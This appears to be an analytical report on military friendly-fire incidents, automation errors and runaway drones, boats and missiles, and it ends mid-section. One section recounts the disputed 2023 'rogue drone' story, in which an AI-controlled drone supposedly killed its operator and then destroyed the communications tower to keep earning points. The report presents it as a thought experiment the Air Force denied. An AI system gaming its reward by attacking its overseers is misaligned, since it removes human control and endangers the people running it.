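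Several checks could have exposed the mistake, but all of them failed or were missing. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not accounted for the Patriots' positions. The RAF had a procedure for flying with a failed transponder, but pilots could use it only if they knew about the failure.

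The inquiry counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. How much they mattered depends on the fault, because a power failure that disabled the entire transponder would have disabled Mode 1 too. A radio call to a headquarters that was following the Tornado's route would have provided a check that did not depend on the transponder.

The Patriot battery worked as designed, so this was a specification error combined with a malfunction in the aircraft. Programmers had written the battery's criteria for anti-radiation missiles to cover the many types in use around the world, and the criteria were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

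The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the Pentagon independent advice, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties during the war, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. The criteria therefore had to distinguish a few missiles from a very large number of friendly aircraft. Suppose that a friendly transponder fails to answer on one flight in 50 (an invented figure) and that a missile never answers. Silence then raises the chance that a track is a missile from about 1 in 4,500 to about 1 in 90. The rest of the evidence has to come from the flight profile, which is weak evidence if it also fits a landing Tornado. The true figure for anti-radiation missiles may have been different. No crew could work this out in a minute, but the people who set the criteria had more time.

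Holding fire would probably have saved the Tornado. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the aircraft's flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and against a real missile each second of delay would have made an interception less likely.

### The F/A-18: an order with two meanings

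After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, units kept their control systems in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be launched until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley infers that commanders wanted a second look at each target before the system could engage it.

The safeguard failed in April, when a radar reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later traced the error to electromagnetic interference. Nobody has attributed it to an opponent, so it counts as a malfunction in this report. The tactical director, a battalion-level officer who supervised several batteries, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the crews to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so readying a launcher also released it to fire, and the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the director either did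 not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

The missile was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker for the final approach and destroys its target by colliding with it. In Hawley's reconstruction, the seeker searched for the ballistic missile, found nothing, and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Nathan White, was flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

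Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board's public summary gives the time available for this decision, but Hawley says ballistic missile engagements are often too short for a unit to ask the Air Force for permission. If his reconstruction is right, better IFF would not have fixed the original error, because the track on the screen did not belong to any aircraft. The crews needed another sensor that could confirm or rule out a missile, as the radars had done for NORAD. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft lacked the communication links and could not reliably match their tracks.

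Hawley calls both shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense. The standby order illustrates what Perrow warned about, because a precaution adopted after the first shootdown added a step that the tactical director misunderstood in the second.

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, then went much further by withdrawing their authority to fire, even in self-defence, and requiring its specific approval for each shot. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No battery fired again during the campaign. By luck, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at them, so it is unknown how many the new rule would have let through. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

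### What the inquiries blamed

| Possible cause | RAF board of inquiry (Tornado only) | Defense Science Board | Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Criteria for anti-radiation missiles far too broad | Software and displays a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft | Automatic logic too rigid for ambiguous cases |
| Training | Crew fully trained, but on generic threats and not on false alarms | Operators taught to trust the software | Too short and built on rote drills |
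| Isolation | Battery lacked its voice and data links | Air defence systems in general could not share a common picture | A lesser theme |
| Identification | Fault in the Tornado; Mode 1 codes missing at the battery | Mode 4 performed very poorly, as it had in exercises | A lesser theme |
| Trust in the system | Doctrine favoured early firing | Operating protocol largely automatic | The Army trusted the system naively after 1991 |

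The three accounts overlap a good deal. Ivor Caplin, the junior defence minister who presented the British findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The accounts differ more over which causes to treat as fundamental and what to do about them.

The RAF board called the Patriot crew fully trained, while Hawley says the Army had not prepared its crews to supervise an automated system. Both statements can be true, because the crew met the Army's standard, which Hawley thinks was too low. He reports that after the 1991 war the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

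The first shortfall the Defense Science Board identified was Mode 4. Exercises had revealed its poor performance for years, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. The Mode 4 problem explains the Tornado shootdown well, since the RAF board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but it explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well if the battery fired at a missile that did not exist. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

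The Defense Science Board and Hawley disagree about the remedy, and this is the disagreement that matters most for later systems. The Board recommended more operator control, with changes to the software, displays and training to support it. Hawley doubts that people can exercise such control well. He quotes an Army general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert while nothing happens, and they lose familiarity with a system they rarely operate by hand. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. He wants crews to use hard cases to learn when to trust the system and when to question it. The Army has since taught operators to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in later tests, especially when events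 did not follow the script.

Hawley wrote much of his account before the accidents, so it is harder to dismiss as hindsight than the official ones. In 1992 he drafted a paper warning the Army about relying on the automatic mode. He says a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened, though Hawley is the only source for that remark.

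Hawley also objected that the Army's board of inquiry relied on hindsight. The board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch and had not done so. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns to support a theory that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents. Hawley similarly criticises the Pentagon for fixing detailed requirements at the start and then proceeding linearly to testing and use.

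None of these critics shows that Patriot would have done better without automation. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine ballistic missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and no Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged caused damage or casualties. The Board also estimated that about 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, two mistaken shots would be an error rate of one in a million. But real targets were so rare that the two shots that hit friendly aircraft made up two of the war's eleven engagements.

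These explanations took far longer than the decisions. The British inquiry lasted 12 months. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* attributes this to a study of the Tornado's IFF and difficulty getting usable technical data from the United States.

### Tower 22: four minutes and no decision

Tower 22 housed about 350 troops near Jordan's borders with Syria and Iraq. Iran-backed militias had been attacking American forces in the region since the start of the war in Gaza, but senior commanders considered this base less exposed than others. A drone struck its living quarters before dawn on 28 January 2024, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people.

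The first explanation came the day after the attack, when *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cited two unnamed officials. They said the troops may have confused the drone with an American one returning at the same time, and so had not tried to shoot it down. About a week after the attack, a Washington Post report, which UAS Vision reposted, gave a different initial assessment, that US forces had probably not detected the drone because it flew low.

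The Army's later investigation, as far as its findings are public, did not uphold the claim of mistaken identity. The Washington Post obtained a copy of the report, although the Army withheld more than half of its 4,500 pages and redacted much of the rest. The Post's account, which Stars and Stripes (2025) published, gives this sequence:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| Just after 4:00 | An intelligence report warns that a militia-linked channel on Telegram has posted about plans for a drone attack; the base's second-in-command tells the watch to "stay vigilant" |
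| 5:30 | The watch team follows an American surveillance drone as it finishes its flight |
| 5:31 | An unknown object appears on the radar, approaching from the south; the team and its powerful camera stay on the American drone |
| 5:35 | The attack drone explodes |

The radar did detect something, and investigators blamed the operations centre for its "failure to interrogate or assess" it. Members of the watch said that they had not seen a drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. They also said that the American drone's landing may have distracted them. This evidence suggests that the landing distracted the crew from the attacking drone, but that nobody confused the two drones. The militia may have timed the attack for the landing, when it could expect the base to have a limited view of other aircraft.

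The remedy depends on whether the crew misidentified the attacker or was distracted. If the crew had mistaken the attacker for a friend, a better IFF system might have saved lives. A distracted crew needs another person watching, or an alarm that sounds for any unidentified object on course for the base. Tower 22's radars could not distinguish drones from other objects, so the crew had to judge for themselves. A Patriot crew had the opposite problem, because its computer gave an aircraft a definite but wrong label.

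The two crews also differed in how free they felt to act. The Patriot crew had clear authority to fire and had practised using it. At Tower 22, an enlisted leader, not an officer, ran the night shift, although the Army considered night the most likely time for an attack. The crew was exhausted from 12-hour shifts and confused about who was responsible for what, and according to the report it "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". The Army later cut shifts to eight hours, assigned more leaders to the base and increased training. Four officers faced disciplinary action, according to the family of one of the dead.

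Some of the responsibility lay with the Army's regional headquarters. Four months before the attack, it had refused the base's request for a system that could shoot down drones, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. It also refused a better radar. The Intercept (2024) cited an Associated Press report that the base had Coyote interceptors, small missiles for use against drones, but the Army had not confirmed this. The Post's account lists only electronic systems for disabling or diverting drones. The watch therefore probably could not have shot the drone down, but it could have tried to jam it and could have ordered everyone to take cover.

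### Why "wait and verify" is not a general rule

The Patriot shootdowns suggest a rule that crews should hold their fire until they have confirmed what they are looking at, which would probably have saved the Tornado. At Tower 22, a crew that applied this rule to every kind of response might have spent the four minutes identifying the object while the soldiers slept, leaving them as exposed as they were with a crew watching the wrong aircraft. The watch at Tower 22 was not following such a rule, since it never treated the object as something that required a decision.

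The threshold for acting depends on how bad each error would be, and this differed greatly between the two cases. For a Patriot crew, if the loss of a friendly aircraft and its crew is about as bad as an anti-radiation missile striking the battery, firing makes sense only when the chance of a real missile exceeds 50%. At Tower 22, an order to take cover would have meant some lost sleep for 350 people. If failing to give that order before a real attack is 1,000 times worse than giving it needlessly, the threshold is about 0.1%. The chance that an unidentified object heading for the base is hostile, an hour and a half after a warning about drones, is well above that. The threshold would rise if the alarm sounded for every bird, because tired soldiers would eventually stop running to the bunkers.

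The value of waiting also depends on whether it will bring new information. The Tornado was about to change course, so the Patriot crew would have learned something just by watching the screen. The Tower 22 drone would have kept coming, and the watch could have learned more only by turning the camera or telephoning another base. The watch could have done either after ordering people to take cover, whereas checking after firing a missile would have been too late.

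A rule that protects friendly aircraft can also help an attacker. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, routes on which coalition aircraft could fly home without being fired at. An opponent who discovers such a corridor can send a drone along it, or time the attack to coincide with a friendly aircraft's landing, as the militia may have done at Tower 22. Corridors are still worth having where friendly flights outnumber missiles by thousands to one, but they help much less at a base that faces frequent drone attacks and has few aircraft of its own.

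### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters on the third day of the American war with Iran. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, confirmed the incident, which Kuwait also acknowledged. The six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation.

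Officials have confirmed who fired, but neither government appears to have publicly explained why. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) was revised on 5 October, according to Military Times' *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles* (2026), but still relied on CENTCOM's March statement for the three aircraft. That statement did not specify whether the shots came from the ground or from another aircraft. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter, but CENTCOM declined to comment.

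Knowing whether a ground crew or a fighter pilot shot down the F-15Es would show which check failed. A ground crew may have only a symbol on a screen and an unanswered IFF challenge. A former Air Force pilot told the magazine that a fighter pilot who gets no friendly reply is then supposed to identify the other aircraft by eye. It is also unclear whether the F-15Es had their transponders on. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before, and Kuwait's defence ministry said that its forces had confronted hostile targets around dawn. Both facts would have made an attack seem more likely to anyone watching for one, but no official finding links them to the shootdown.

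The magazine also describes an earlier case, from December 2024, in which the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 as it prepared to land on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. Like the Tornado and White's aircraft in 2003, the F/A-18 was returning from a mission. Returning aircraft and attackers both have to fly towards the ships or bases that air defence crews are protecting.

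Another American fighter, an F-16, crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CENTCOM's statement, quoted in HuffPost Greece's *Αμερικανικό F-16 έπεσε στα Στενά του Ορμούζ* (2026), confirmed only that the pilot had ejected near Oman and was in good condition, and that the exact cause was under investigation. *Iran's military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash* (2026) reports Iran's claim that another American F-16 shot it down by mistake. Raw Story's *US fighter jet crash takes humiliating turn* (2026) relays accounts from unnamed sources who also suspected friendly fire. As of 5 December, CENTCOM had confirmed neither account.

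## Uncrewed vehicles that stopped obeying their own operators

A force that loses control of its own drone already knows whose aircraft it is, unlike an air defence crew watching a screen, but it has to choose between trying to recover the drone and destroying it. American commanders faced this choice over Afghanistan in 2009 and near Washington in 2010. In 2025, people near a runaway US Navy test boat in California had about three minutes to react.

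### What a vehicle does after a lost link

A lost link is the loss of the communications connection between an uncrewed vehicle and its operator. Links fail often enough that engineers program a response in advance:

| Programmed response | What it depends on | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Circle and wait | Enough fuel and clear airspace | The fuel runs out before the link returns |
| Return to base | Navigation, controls and a correct stored route | Jamming misleads the navigation, or the routine never starts |
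| Land at once | Open ground below | The aircraft comes down among people or in enemy hands |
| Stop (boats) | Little traffic | The boat becomes an obstacle |
| Shut down the engine | An empty area below | The owner loses an aircraft whose link might have returned |

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an armed drone loses its signal on the final approach to a target. The operator cannot abort the attack or see whether it is continuing. The agency therefore wants commanders to set the priorities before launch, which it calls a "human-before-the-loop" approach.

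Stopping an uncrewed boat can lead to accidents. In August 2024, a civilian research boat was holding its position on Lake Erie while a pilot supervised it remotely from home. A motorboat hit it at about 20 knots. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*, the US transport safety board found that nobody had monitored the research boat adequately and that other boaters could hardly see it. In May 2025, Navy testers tried to launch 30 drone boats, but the boats rejected their commands and idled automatically. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, quoting the Wall Street Journal, says the drifting boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

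### The Reaper over Afghanistan, 2009

The MQ-9 Reaper is a five-ton, remotely flown aircraft that can carry up to 14 Hellfire missiles. On 13 September 2009, the crew of an armed Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan lost "positive control", meaning they could no longer connect to the aircraft or send it commands. It stayed on a course that would take it out of Afghan airspace, towards Tajikistan.

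Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) gives the fullest account, based on New York Times reporting on Pentagon documents that WikiLeaks released. After operators repeatedly failed to regain control of the MQ-9 Reaper, commanders sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram Airfield as a last resort, and its missile knocked out the Reaper's engine. The controller regained the link at the last minute and deliberately steered the Reaper into a remote mountainside. U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), a statement issued the day of the crash, mentions neither the missile nor the restored link. It says only that a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" and that there were no reports of civilian injuries.

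The operators knew that the Reaper was armed and where it was heading, but they did not know why it had stopped responding to their commands. A working lost-link routine should have turned it back or kept it circling, so the routine may have failed, or someone may have loaded the wrong route. In *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, Harwood quotes an Air Force spokesman who declined to speculate and said an investigation would look for the cause. The Air Force does not appear to have published a finding.

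Public accounts do not name the officer who ordered the shot. Both aircraft belonged to the Air Force, so the decision probably stayed within the command running the air campaign. The time commanders had to decide is also unpublished. Bagram is roughly 250 kilometres from the Tajik border, about a 15-minute flight for a fighter, so they probably had at least that long.

Shooting meant losing the Reaper, whatever it would have done next. If the commanders judged an armed Reaper loose over Tajikistan to be ten times worse than losing the aircraft, shooting made sense once the chance of a crossing passed 10%. After several failed attempts to restore the link, the chance was surely higher. But they had no reason to shoot early, because the link might return at any moment and the fighter could still fire a few minutes later. Waiting became risky only near the border. The restored link suggests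 that waiting a little longer might have saved the aircraft, although nobody could have known that beforehand.

### The Fire Scout near Washington, 2010

The MQ-8B Fire Scout is an uncrewed Navy helicopter that weighs about 3,150 pounds. On 2 August 2010, operators lost contact with one about 75 minutes into a test flight from a Navy airfield in Maryland. FlightGlobal's *Fire Scout restrictions after lost link* says the helicopter's programming should have brought it back to base. Instead, it flew 23 miles north-northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington.

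The air defence command, rather than the drone's operators, had to decide whether to shoot. In AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010), Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who headed NORAD, said his command could wait for the helicopter to run out of fuel and come down, with luck, on farmland, or shoot it down, possibly over a populated area. NORAD was about to send F-16s when the operators regained control. Winnefeld said his command had reviewed its options but was "not close" to shooting.

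AFP reports that the helicopter was out of control for 20 minutes, while ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) says roughly 30. It never came within 40 miles of the capital. At the average speed these figures imply, it would have needed another 35 to 50 minutes to get there, if it had the fuel. NORAD therefore had time to let the Navy keep trying to regain control.

The operators recovered the helicopter by switching to another ground control station. Someone who assumed that the aircraft had stopped accepting commands would not have thought to try this. Captain Tim Dunigan, the programme manager, blamed a "software anomaly" that let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action contributed. On this account, a malfunction disabled the routine that engineers had written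 for this situation. The Navy grounded its Fire Scouts for seven weeks and, according to Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010), moved the flights to Arizona.

### The drone boats off California, 2025

The Navy's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) is a 16-foot boat made by BlackSea Technologies. On 23 June 2025, support vessels were towing several GARCs out of a harbour for a test of autonomy software from L3Harris and Anduril. The crews had put the engines in neutral and were supposed to leave the software off until the boats were well out to sea.

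Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces an account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a command that unlocked the autonomous mode of a GARC, an uncrewed boat. In that mode the GARC had to stay 80 metres from every other object, but a rope tied it to a towboat. It sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The GARC then turned back and accelerated towards the capsized vessel, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain put his boat in its path while a third crew pulled out the man, who was not seriously hurt.

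The distance rule makes sense in open water, but a boat on a short tow rope cannot obey it, so the accident involved both a human slip and a specification error. The captain in danger could see that the GARC was moving when it should not, but he could not take control of it. Whoever held the remote controls presumably had the authority to stop it, but the episode lasted only three minutes. Afterwards, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of the boat's current mode. L3Harris, whose software was running on the GARC, said the operator did not work for the company.

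The Navy's first explanation was much less detailed. It told DefenseScoop that the uncrewed vessel had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when the reporter asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

In a separate test in July, a boat stalled and another ran over it. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the drifting boat as a Corsair, made by Saronic, and the other as a GARC, which hit a wave, rode over the Corsair's foredeck and apparently carried on. Officials knew the Corsair had stopped and were trying to fix its software when the GARC hit it. Public accounts don't include how long they had or who could have halted the GARC. A Reuters report carried by TRT World cites one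 anonymous source who attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. This explanation is plausible but poorly supported, since the Navy and both boat makers declined to comment.

No boat carried live ammunition in these tests, but the stakes were higher a year later. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that American forces used three Corsairs to strike an Iranian naval base in July 2026, and that a GARC took part in a live-fire exercise that sank a retired warship the same month.

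### Why the decision is easier for the owner

A vehicle's owner can usually rule out a hostile order by asking its own headquarters. Navy staff knew nobody had sent the Fire Scout towards Washington, and CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that the civil aviation authority was told the helicopter was the Navy's. The owner also knows what the vehicle is carrying. Stopping the Reaper was urgent because it carried missiles, whereas the Fire Scout was apparently unarmed.

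The owner can also try things an outsider cannot, such as a second ground station or a different radio channel, and each attempt reveals something about the fault. If they all fail, destroying the vehicle means a financial loss but no deaths, so the threshold for acting is far lower than it was for the Patriot crews. American forces sometimes destroy a drone even after it is down. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) describes a Reaper whose crew flew it without power for nearly ten minutes before a forced landing in 2025. US forces then destroyed it, presumably to keep its equipment from others.

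This advantage shrinks when people are nearby. Winnefeld had to consider the people under the Fire Scout, and nobody could have fired on the runaway GARC without endangering the captain in the water.

### What the owner still cannot know

Ruling out a hostile order from one's own side does not rule out interference, since a jammed link and a broken one look alike at first. Four losses of the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, show how long the answer can take:

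| Date | What the crew lost | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| February 2009 | All communications | An electrical failure; the aircraft then shut down its engine as programmed |
| April 2009 | The link carrying data from the aircraft, which had one Hellfire aboard | Probably a short circuit, in wreckage found the next day |
| May 2009 | The link carrying data from the aircraft | No cause, wreckage or crash site |
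| September 2017 | Control, 16 hours into the mission | A lost link, for "unknown reasons"; aircraft never found |

Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009) appeared more than seven months after the February crash. An investigation can also end without an answer, as it did for the May loss (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force officials release Predator accident report*, 2009) and the 2017 loss (Aviation Today, *Lost satellite link caused 2017 MQ-1B mishap, Air Force accident report finds*, 2019). All four crews had much the same evidence in the first minutes. An electrical fault is the best guess for the unexplained cases, since it caused the two that investigators solved, but two cases are a small sample.

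When a whole fleet depends on one supplier, a fault there can disrupt many vehicles at once and look like jamming or another attack. In August 2025, dozens of Navy drone boats sat idle off California for most of an hour because Starlink, the commercial satellite network that connected them, had failed worldwide. TechRadar's *A Starlink outage left dozens of unmanned US Navy vessels stranded*, which relays a Reuters investigation, adds that tests in April had also overloaded the connection. The quickest check is whether the supplier's other customers have lost service too.

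Outsiders have even less information. After the Fire Scout incident, WeLiveSecurity's *Rise of the machines* (2010) asked whether malware could have been responsible and called the Navy's explanation speculative. It offered no evidence of malware, but no outsider could inspect the software.

A neighbouring state sees only an armed aircraft approaching its border. If the Reaper had crossed, Tajik officers would have had to take an American explanation on trust. Even allies can misidentify a drone. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) reports that in February 2024 a German frigate in the Red Sea fired two missiles at an American Reaper and missed with both.

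### The "rogue drone" of 2023

In spring 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who worked on AI testing for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that learned to attack its own operator. In his story, the drone earned points for destroying air defence missiles, but the operator sometimes told it to hold fire. The drone killed the operator because those orders kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the orders.

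*Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) quotes the Air Force's denial: "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation." A spokesperson said the service had run no such simulation and that Hamilton's remarks were probably taken out of context. Hamilton also said he had misspoken. The Air Force had an obvious interest in denying the story, but nobody has produced a test record, a date or a second witness to contradict the denial.

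Hamilton's wording caused much of the confusion. He told the story in the past tense, as something "we" had done in simulation, and the society published it in its conference summary. News sites and social media users then repeated it as the result of a test. Some readers also missed the word "simulation" and thought a real person had died. The articles all relied on the same talk, so each new one only appeared to add confirmation. Similarly, the errors that several command posts displayed in 1980 came from a single chip.

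The story was also easy to believe because its logic is sound. A program that maximises a badly designed score can learn to remove whatever lowers that score, which would be a specification error. But the possibility of this happening is no evidence of how often it does, and a commander who treats the story as a precedent will overestimate the chance that an unresponsive drone has turned against its operators.

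Journalists were already using the language of revolt in 2009, when SatNews' *Machine Rebellion Begins* said that the Reaper over Afghanistan had "rebelled against its human controllers". But the aircraft only held its course, which is no sign of a purpose. The GARC that turned towards its capsized towboat looked far more hostile, but a mistaken command from the dock had started the sequence.

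## A foreign machine crosses the border: Pakistan in 2022 and Poland in 2025

Pakistani and Polish officers have had to judge a neighbour's machine inside their own airspace, a task Tajik officers never faced in 2009 because the runaway Reaper crashed before reaching Tajikistan. On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan, and on the night of 9–10 September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland.

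### The missile over Pakistan

The missile was very likely a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. It flies itself along waypoints that the launch crew loads beforehand. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022), a reconstruction of the accident, the BrahMos appears to have no self-destruct mechanism, so nobody in India could stop it after launch. The next day, Pakistani officers published most of the times listed below. The time of the turn is an estimate based on the speed they reported.

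| Pakistan time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:43:43 | Radar detects an object 104 km inside India, near Sirsa, flying southwest at Mach 2.5 to 3 |
| About 18:45 | After 70 to 80 km, the object turns northwest |
| 18:46:45 | It crosses the border |
| 18:50:29 | It crashes near the town of Mian Channu, 124 km inside Pakistan |

Pakistan's air force therefore had roughly 90 seconds between the turn and the border, and less than four minutes after that. Kadidal and Gairola, writing for the defence publisher Janes, quote the army's spokesman as saying that the object "suddenly manoeuvred towards Pakistani territory". Pakistani officials thought that it had been heading for an Indian firing range before it turned. Anyone who believed this at the time would have taken the first minute and a half of the flight for an ordinary test.

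Pakistan's air force did not try to shoot the missile down. Officials explained that peacetime measures differ from those for war or a crisis. Their explanation describes a rule set in advance more than a judgement about this missile, and it leaves open whether Pakistan could have hit something so fast.

Retaliation was a separate decision that Pakistan could postpone. A crew has to intercept a missile before it lands, but a government loses little by waiting a day to examine the wreckage. The missile had damaged civilian property but injured nobody, and by the next day officials were calling it "certainly unarmed". Meanwhile, Pakistan took reversible precautions. According to Indian press reports cited by the Federation of American Scientists, Pakistan grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert. The bases stayed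 on alert until 14 March, three days after India called the launch an accident.

Indian officials say that Pakistan's published map of the track was wrong and that the missile took off near Ambala, about 175 km from Sirsa. The Federation of American Scientists considers the Indian account of the launch site more likely, because India has a known BrahMos base near Ambala and none near Sirsa. Pakistan's figures are also inconsistent unless the missile slowed down, since covering 124 km in under four minutes means an average of about 2,000 km an hour, well below Mach 2.5 at that altitude. An error of this kind did no harm when tensions were low, but in a crisis, officers who misread the track could also misread the target.

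### An explanation two days late

India and Pakistan have military hotlines for such emergencies, but Pakistani officials say India did not use them. The Indian government first commented on 11 March, two days after the crash and a day after Pakistan's press conference. In a statement quoted in Janes' *Technical fault causes Indian missile to crash in Pakistan*, it blamed "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, called the incident "deeply regrettable" and announced a court of enquiry.

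Indian officials then changed their explanation and attributed the launch to human error, with possible lapses by a group captain and a few others. This version is more plausible, because Indian defence sources said that a launch required someone to bypass mechanical and software locks and enter codes. But the Federation of American Scientists gives a reason to be cautious about it. India had just agreed to sell the missile to the Philippines for $375 million, and a careless crew is less damaging to exports than a faulty product. The inquiry ended in dismissals, and the Indian Air Force later gave its account of the launch to the Delhi High Court, as TurDef's *India explains the BrahMos accident in Pakistani territory* reports.

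Pakistani critics objected to India's conduct as well as its account. CASS, a Pakistani research institute, pointed out that India spoke only after Pakistan had made the incident public, and then revised what it had said. Pakistan's foreign ministry protested that the missile could have endangered passenger flights, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, and India had issued no notice to keep aircraft away. A security official quoted in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* called the admission "very nonchalant" and asked what it implied about Indian safety mechanisms.

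The Express Tribune's *BrahMos misadventure* treats "deliberate design" as one of two possible explanations for India's missile launch, and ISSI, an institute in Islamabad, says the launch raises questions about India's intentions. India could conceivably have been secretly testing Pakistan's radars, since it could have watched how Pakistan reacted. But an accident remains by far the more likely explanation, because neither source offers direct evidence of such a plan, and the episode embarrassed India and ended the careers of some of its own officers.

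The missile might have looked different during the Balakot crisis of 2019, when India and Pakistan were exchanging air strikes and Pakistan publicly signalled that it had activated the body that directs its nuclear weapons. After the 2022 crash, a Pakistani official told Reuters that the BrahMos could carry a nuclear warhead. An American intelligence centre lists it as conventional, but an officer with four minutes left would probably not have relied on a foreign reference list.

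### Twenty drones over Poland

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, Russia attacked Ukraine with 415 drones and 43 missiles, by the Ukrainian air force's count. Some of the drones entered Poland from Ukraine and Belarus. The Media Line's *In a First, Poland Shoots Down Russian Drones, Cites 'Reckless' Airspace Incursion* reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament of 19 incursions. Polish and allied aircraft shot down three or four of the drones, the last at 6:45 a.m. The authorities closed airports and told people in three eastern regions to stay indoors. Searchers later recovered 16 drones, including one on a territorial defence base near Warsaw (Euromaidan Press, *Russian drone fell on a Polish military base near Warsaw*, 2025).

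Because the drones had nobody aboard, the threshold for firing was low, and Polish commanders did not need to know why the drones had come. The reason mattered for the political response, and ministers settled on one within hours. EBU Spotlight's *Disinformation floods social media as Russian drones invade Polish airspace* quotes Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski, who said that day that the drones "did not veer off course, but were deliberately targeted". A deputy prime minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said that anyone who questioned this was helping Russian disinformation. Russia does spread disinformation about such events, but his rule would also have silenced an honest investigator who found evidence that the drones had strayed.

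Others suggested that the drones had entered Poland by accident. Belarus's deputy defence minister said that they had "lost their way" after jamming disrupted their navigation, and that Belarus had exchanged information about them with Poland and Lithuania from 11 p.m. to 4 a.m. President Donald Trump said that the incursion might have been a mistake. OSW's *Weaken, divide and deter* (2025) summarises the Russian defence ministry's statement, which did not admit to an accident. The ministry said that it had designated no targets in Poland, that the drones in question could fly no more than 700 km, and that it was ready to consult the Polish ministry.

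### A probe or lost navigation

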